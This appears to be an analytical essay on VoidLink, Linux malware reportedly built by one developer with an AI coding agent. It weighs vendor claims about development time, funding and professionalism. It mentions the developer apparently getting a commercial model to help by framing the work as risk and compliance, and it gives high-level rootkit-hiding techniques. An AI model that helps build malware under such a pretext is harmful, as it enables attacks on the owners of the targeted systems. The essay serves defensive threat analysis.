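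Check Point dated the first functional implant to early December. Development continued after that, and the samples in the January report still had unfinished features. The March digest says that a 30-week project for three teams took less than a week, but this treats the first working version as the whole plan. The 30-week figure was probably also a model's estimate, so it is a poor measure of how much time AI saved.

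### The earlier victims and the version numbers

Talos reported victims from September. If Talos is right that those intrusions involved version 1.0 and that the leaked plans were for version 2.0, the developer spent that week in November and December rebuilding a tool that already worked well enough for real intrusions.

The Hacker News (2026) asked Check Point about this in February. Pedro Drimel Neto, who leads Check Point's malware analysis, replied that the company had seen no evidence of VoidLink in use in September. He said it could not verify activity outside its own data, but he did not say that Talos was wrong.

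The existing code that the developer gave the agent might have been Talos's version 1.0. But Check Point describes that code as minimal, so it seems unlikely that it could support intrusions at several organisations. Version 1.0 may have been very simple, or the developer may have supplied only part of it.

The version numbers inside VoidLink do not clarify its development timeline. Rath told Cybersecurity Today that the program he first found contained text identifying it as version 3 of the implant's core, and most of the plugins in Check Point Research's first report also have "v3" in their names. If the plans from late November were for version 2.0, it would be odd for the whole framework to have reached version 3 within days. The numbers probably count different things, such as versions of the core or the plugin interface. If the label was an AI model's habit, as Sysdig suggested, it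 would be even less informative.

Elastic's files contain at least four generations of the rootkit, but these do not necessarily mean a longer history, because an agent can write several versions of a program in a day and Elastic does not date the individual files. One of the builds on Check Point's January list already contained the eBPF program that hides network connections, so the developer had settled on that solution by the middle of January, though some of the failed attempts could be from before November.

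Talos also mentions a reported development time of "around two months", which probably covers a different period from Check Point's figure. About seven weeks passed between the earliest plan and Check Point's first report, so Talos may have meant the time it took to build the framework described in that report. Talos thought a small team would struggle to build it even in that time without AI.

The evidence supports the claim that an agent helped the developer turn existing notes and code into a working implant in about a week, and into a much fuller framework in about seven weeks. That is very fast, but the stronger claim that one person took VoidLink from a bare idea to a finished framework in under a week is unsupported.

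### A successor in another language

Rath also announces in his summary that Check Point has found a successor to VoidLink, rewritten in the programming language Rust. He presents it as an example of how easily developers can now move a design from one language to another. Once a specification describes what each part must do, an agent can rewrite the parts, and the new files may not match signatures made for the old ones.

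Rath expects attackers to go further and generate new code for every copy of their malware, using each copy only once. The Rust version gives this prediction only limited support, because it shows a single rewrite of the framework. Runtime monitoring should still help, since a rewritten rootkit has to load into the kernel like the old one.

Rath does not say in the summary who wrote the successor or whether anyone has used it. The successor's author may be VoidLink's original developer or someone who copied the exposed files.

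## Why Check Point likened it to professional, well-funded work

Check Point made this comparison in four publications in January 2026, two on the 13th and two about a week later. In its first blog post, Check Point Research saw "planning and investment typically associated with professional threat actors" and contrasted such actors with opportunistic attackers. In a more restrained technical report published the same day, the researchers stressed the developers' expertise and suspected a commercial purpose, but did not estimate how many people had worked on VoidLink or what it had cost.

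Check Point used the word "well-funded" later, in *VoidLink Signals the Start of a New Era in AI-Generated Malware*, which its blog listing dates to 19 January. There it said VoidLink had a level of structure "typically seen in well-funded teams". VoidLink had at first looked like the work of a large organisation or a commercial cyber operation. In the research report of 20 January, Check Point Research added that the leaked plans, taken at face value, had suggested a well-resourced organisation.

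By the time Check Point used its strongest wording, its researchers had concluded that one person had probably built VoidLink with AI. They used that wording only to describe their earlier impression, which they no longer held.

In its March digest, Check Point Research recalled an initial assessment that several people had probably worked together on VoidLink for months. Neither of the 13 January publications contains that assessment. The researchers may well have held it privately, but their published views changed less than the digest implies.

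### Skilled, professional and well-funded

A skilled developer knows how to make difficult software work. A professional one follows the methods and standards of people who write software for a living. A well-funded one can pay for staff, equipment and time.

These qualities don't always go together. A student may be an excellent kernel programmer but have no money and no patience for testing. A ransomware gang may run like a business but rent all its software, and a government agency may pay a large team that writes poor code.

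Code is fairly direct evidence of skill, since somebody or something had to know how to write it, but it is weaker evidence of how people worked. It is evidence of funding only if such code is expensive to produce, and Check Point's comparison depended on that assumption.

Check Point's publications mention four things that could point to a professional, well-funded group: the number of features, the range of skills, the orderly design and documentation, and the control panel. Check Point did not explain its reasoning step by step.

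### The amount of work

Check Point Research cited the "sheer number of features" as a sign that the developers intended to build something sophisticated. A human team would probably need months to write three kinds of rootkit, dozens of plugins, a server and a web panel, and someone would normally be paying their salaries.

The development record undermines this argument because an AI agent wrote nearly all the code and had produced most of the 88,000 lines after about a week. A large program is no longer good evidence of many hours of human labour.

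Counting features can also make attackers look less dangerous than they are. In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic disrupted an espionage campaign that got the highest possible score on the company's risk scale, although the attackers used only about as many techniques as medium-risk attackers. The campaign stood out because the attackers had an AI agent coordinate the techniques.

An agent probably saves less time on testing a rootkit than on writing it. The files that Elastic Security Labs examined include six versions of an eBPF program for hiding running programs, besides the ten for hiding network connections. The developer apparently gave up on using eBPF to hide programs, since the finished rootkit hides them with the kernel module instead.

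Somebody had to try such versions on real systems, see what went wrong and ask for another. That takes patience, but one person with a few virtual machines could do it.

### The range of skills

Check Point Research was impressed by the developers' command of Go, Zig, C and React, a toolkit for building web pages. Companies often have different people write kernel code, server software and web pages, so a product that combines all three can look like the work of several specialists.

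However, a language model can write code in all four languages, and a model probably also wrote the plan that divides them among three teams. Even without AI, an experienced programmer may know all four.

Check Point called VoidLink far more advanced than typical Linux malware, but that is a fairly low standard, since by its own account malware developers often overlook Linux. The researchers told Underhill that they had thought they might be looking at "just any Linux rootkit", so they were understandably surprised to find a whole framework. But a developer doesn't need a large team to exceed expectations like these.

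Sysdig made the most detailed case that a skilled person was involved. The agent could have supplied the Chinese comments and the kernel knowledge, but the choice of Zig is better evidence of that person's involvement. Sysdig thinks the choice was deliberate, because security tools are not yet tuned to recognise programs written in Zig, and a model without instructions on which language to use would probably have picked a more common one. But Sysdig also describes Zig as part of a growing trend in attack tools, so the developer may only have been following that trend.

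VoidLink's most original feature is the server that builds a rootkit component for each target. Sysdig says this solves a hard problem. If the developer thought of it, it is the best sign of expertise in the framework, but the AI model could have suggested it.

Elastic calls VoidLink's way of hiding connections "elegant", but the developer reached it only after a series of failed attempts, so it may have come partly from persistence.

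Even so, Check Point, Sysdig and Elastic all describe a developer who understood the subject. "Skilled" is therefore the best supported of the three descriptions, though the developer may have been more skilled at design and testing than at programming.

### Orderly design and documentation

VoidLink's well-organised framework made Check Point think of a professional team. Sysdig noticed a similar quality in the uniform debug messages, but thought of a language model instead.

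Sysdig's explanation fits better. Programmers on a team have different habits, and some of these differences usually remain even with a style guide. A single model following one set of coding standards should produce more uniform code.

Check Point suspected a commercial purpose partly because of thorough documentation, but the first report does not specify which documents the researchers meant. If they meant the leaked plans, then the "thorough documentation" cited on 13 January is the same evidence as the plans that suggested a well-resourced organisation.

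The design was inconsistent in places. Sysdig found that the first loader disguises its server's address, though analysts can easily reverse the disguise, while the second loader stores the address in plain text. The two loaders may not have been reviewed together.

In the March digest, Check Point Research called the results "indistinguishable from professional team-based engineering". Downing came close to the opposite view. He wrote that professional malware developers keep log messages short or cryptic, avoid structured documentation in their code and remove debug information, but the implant he studied was full of clear messages. Infosecurity Magazine's *VoidLink Malware Exhibits Multi-Cloud Capabilities and AI Code* makes the same point about experienced malware developers.

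Assessments of VoidLink's professionalism differed because they applied different standards. VoidLink looks more professional as software engineering than as malware. Clear messages and consistent structure are useful in ordinary software because other programmers have to maintain it, but in malware they help the analysts who are trying to stop it.

Spec-driven development is also professional in the sense that software companies use it. But anyone can adopt it, so its use does not show that the developer was a professional.

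### The control panel and "defense contractor grade"

A web panel with a builder and menus for every stage of an attack suggests that other people would use the framework, perhaps customers or a sponsor's staff. A developer who works alone and only for himself has less need of one.

This argument was stronger when a panel took weeks to build. With an agent, a developer can add one for convenience, or because the model included it in the plan. The panel is still some evidence that the developer expected other users, but those users could have been a few friends.

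Cisco Talos went further than Check Point in one respect and called VoidLink "defense contractor grade", mainly because its user roles and record of operators' actions allow oversight. Talos was describing the framework's quality and did not claim that a defence contractor had built it.

The user roles and activity log that reminded Talos of a contractor may have come from a pretext. In the instructions, the developer asked the model for an overview of risk and compliance, perhaps only to get it to help, and the model might well have added these features in response.

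No one has published a test of this idea. Check Point could test it by checking whether the leaked plans link these features to compliance. Until someone does, the features are poor evidence of a customer with managers and lawyers.

### What VoidLink may have cost

None of the published analyses estimates what VoidLink cost. The known expenses are small: a paid subscription to a coding tool and a few rented servers. The developer may also have paid for test machines.

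According to the March digest, some criminals want to run their own AI models because commercial providers restrict their models and close the accounts of people who misuse them. Forum users estimated that such a model would cost $5,000 to $50,000 and take 3 to 12 months to train. One seller of attack tools concluded that running a model locally was not worth the trouble. VoidLink's developer avoided this expense by getting a commercial product to do the work.

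None of the main analyses describes anything in VoidLink that would clearly have been expensive, such as an exploit for a flaw nobody else knew about. But a well-funded company or government agency could have paid one skilled person to build it with the same subscription, and the program wouldn't show that salary. The development record removes the main reason to believe in a large budget, but it doesn't rule one out.

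### The exposed directory

The open directory is the hardest fact to reconcile with a professional group, since one would expect people who hide malware so carefully to protect the files on their own server. Ansaldo (2026), in *How VoidLink Signals the Dawn of Machine-Built Malware*, calls this a paradox because the implant looks professional but its developer made basic security mistakes.

Large groups make mistakes too, and one careless member can expose everyone's work. But Check Point found several security failures, and a well-run group would normally have someone who checks its servers.

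Mayuresh Dani, a research manager at the security company Qualys, said in Hackread's *VoidLink Malware Puts Cloud Systems on High Alert With Custom Built Attacks* that VoidLink was still in development when researchers found it. That would explain leftovers such as the debug symbols, but not the directory. Unfinished malware needs at least as much protection as finished malware, because an early leak lets defenders prepare before the tool is in wide use.

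According to Ansaldo, researchers have not determined whether the developer left the directory open on purpose. A motive is hard to imagine, since the leak gave Check Point the source code and much of the project's history. A large group trying to pass as one person would also be unlikely to expose plans for three teams.

The directory is therefore good evidence against a professional operation, meaning an organisation with working security procedures. It is much weaker evidence about skill or money, because a very good programmer can still be careless about running a server.

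Researchers can seldom see how someone made a piece of malware unless that person slips up, so the well-documented cases of AI-built malware will mostly involve careless developers. Those cases don't show that people who build malware with AI tend to be careless. Check Point Research raised a related worry when it asked how many other AI-built frameworks had left no evidence of how they were made.

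### Whether the AI's role was invisible before the leak

In the March digest, Check Point Research said that AI involvement in VoidLink was "invisible until it was exposed" by the developer's security failure, although Sysdig had already suspected it from the compiled programs. Check Point Research also advised analysts to assume from the start that AI may have helped write any malware, even if they see no sign of it.

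Companies can edit web pages after publication, so the 16 January date on Sysdig's analysis does not by itself prove that the original version included the estimate of AI assistance.

A Sysdig briefing gives 16 January as the publication date of its conclusion about a skilled developer who used AI. This is consistent with The Hacker News's January article on Check Point's second report, which quoted the conclusion and reported that Sysdig had published it late the previous week.

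The Hacker News does not mention the 70–80% figure, so it cannot confirm that the original version included that number. Hackread's summary of Sysdig's analysis does not mention AI. It also reports that VoidLink looks for 14 security products, whereas Sysdig's page now lists 11, so either the page has changed or Hackread counted differently. But a short news summary can easily omit part of a long analysis, and The Hacker News is much better evidence because it quotes the passage.

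Sysdig's success does not mean that analysts can reliably recognise AI-written malware. None of the VoidLink analyses reports how often the same signs appear in human-written malware, and a careful developer could remove many of them.

*AI Security 2026* (2026), a report by the British security company Sophos, gives better support for Check Point's general advice. It warns that AI assistance often leaves no trace in the data that security products collect from an attack. In one case, Sophos had unusually good evidence because the development framework was still on a device it could examine. Sophos thinks AI-assisted attacks are probably more common than any security company can prove.

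### Code quality as evidence of resources

Well-written malware is evidence of a well-funded group only to the extent that such groups produce it more often than everyone else. Before coding agents, they probably did so far more often. Eli Smadja of Check Point told The Hacker News that a platform like VoidLink had previously required coordinated teams and significant resources.

The difference is now smaller, but good malware is still not available to everyone. In the same article, The Hacker News cites a paper in which the security company Group-IB argues that criminals now sell malware development as a service to anyone with a credit card. Check Point Research was more sceptical in its March digest, finding that criminal AI services had largely failed to deliver what they promised and that most forum users' attempts to make malware with AI were still fairly crude.

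Check Point thinks the most capable developers leave few traces on forums, so forums may give a misleading picture. Even so, the digest suggests that good malware is still evidence of skill and method, though it is now much weaker evidence of funding.

A wealthy sponsor has as much reason as a lone developer to save time with AI, so the use of AI is not evidence of a small or poor group either. *AI-Powered Espionage Campaign Targets Government Linux Infrastructure* (Porat and Fakterman, 2026) describes attackers who used custom malware against government systems. The Hacker News' *Government Linux Servers Targeted With SysGoRAT and Suspected AI-Generated Scripts* (2026) appears to cover the same campaign.

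That campaign seems more likely than VoidLink to have had a sponsor, mainly because of its targets rather than the quality of the malware. Government secrets are mostly valuable to other governments, so the targets give some idea of who might be paying.

Security companies still describe newer malware with words like "sophisticated." TrendAI's *Prompting the Payload* uses that word for RedC2, an "AI-powered" Linux implant that spread through a public collection of JavaScript packages. A few years ago, readers might reasonably have taken the word as a hint that a capable team made the malware, but now it describes the program without indicating who made it.

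Attackers' behaviour over months may be a better guide to their resources than their code. A group that breaks into many carefully chosen organisations and uses what it steals probably needs people and money, although agents are beginning to take over some of that work. There is little evidence of this kind for VoidLink. Talos saw no sign of specific targeting, and a small criminal group could also have been active since 2019.
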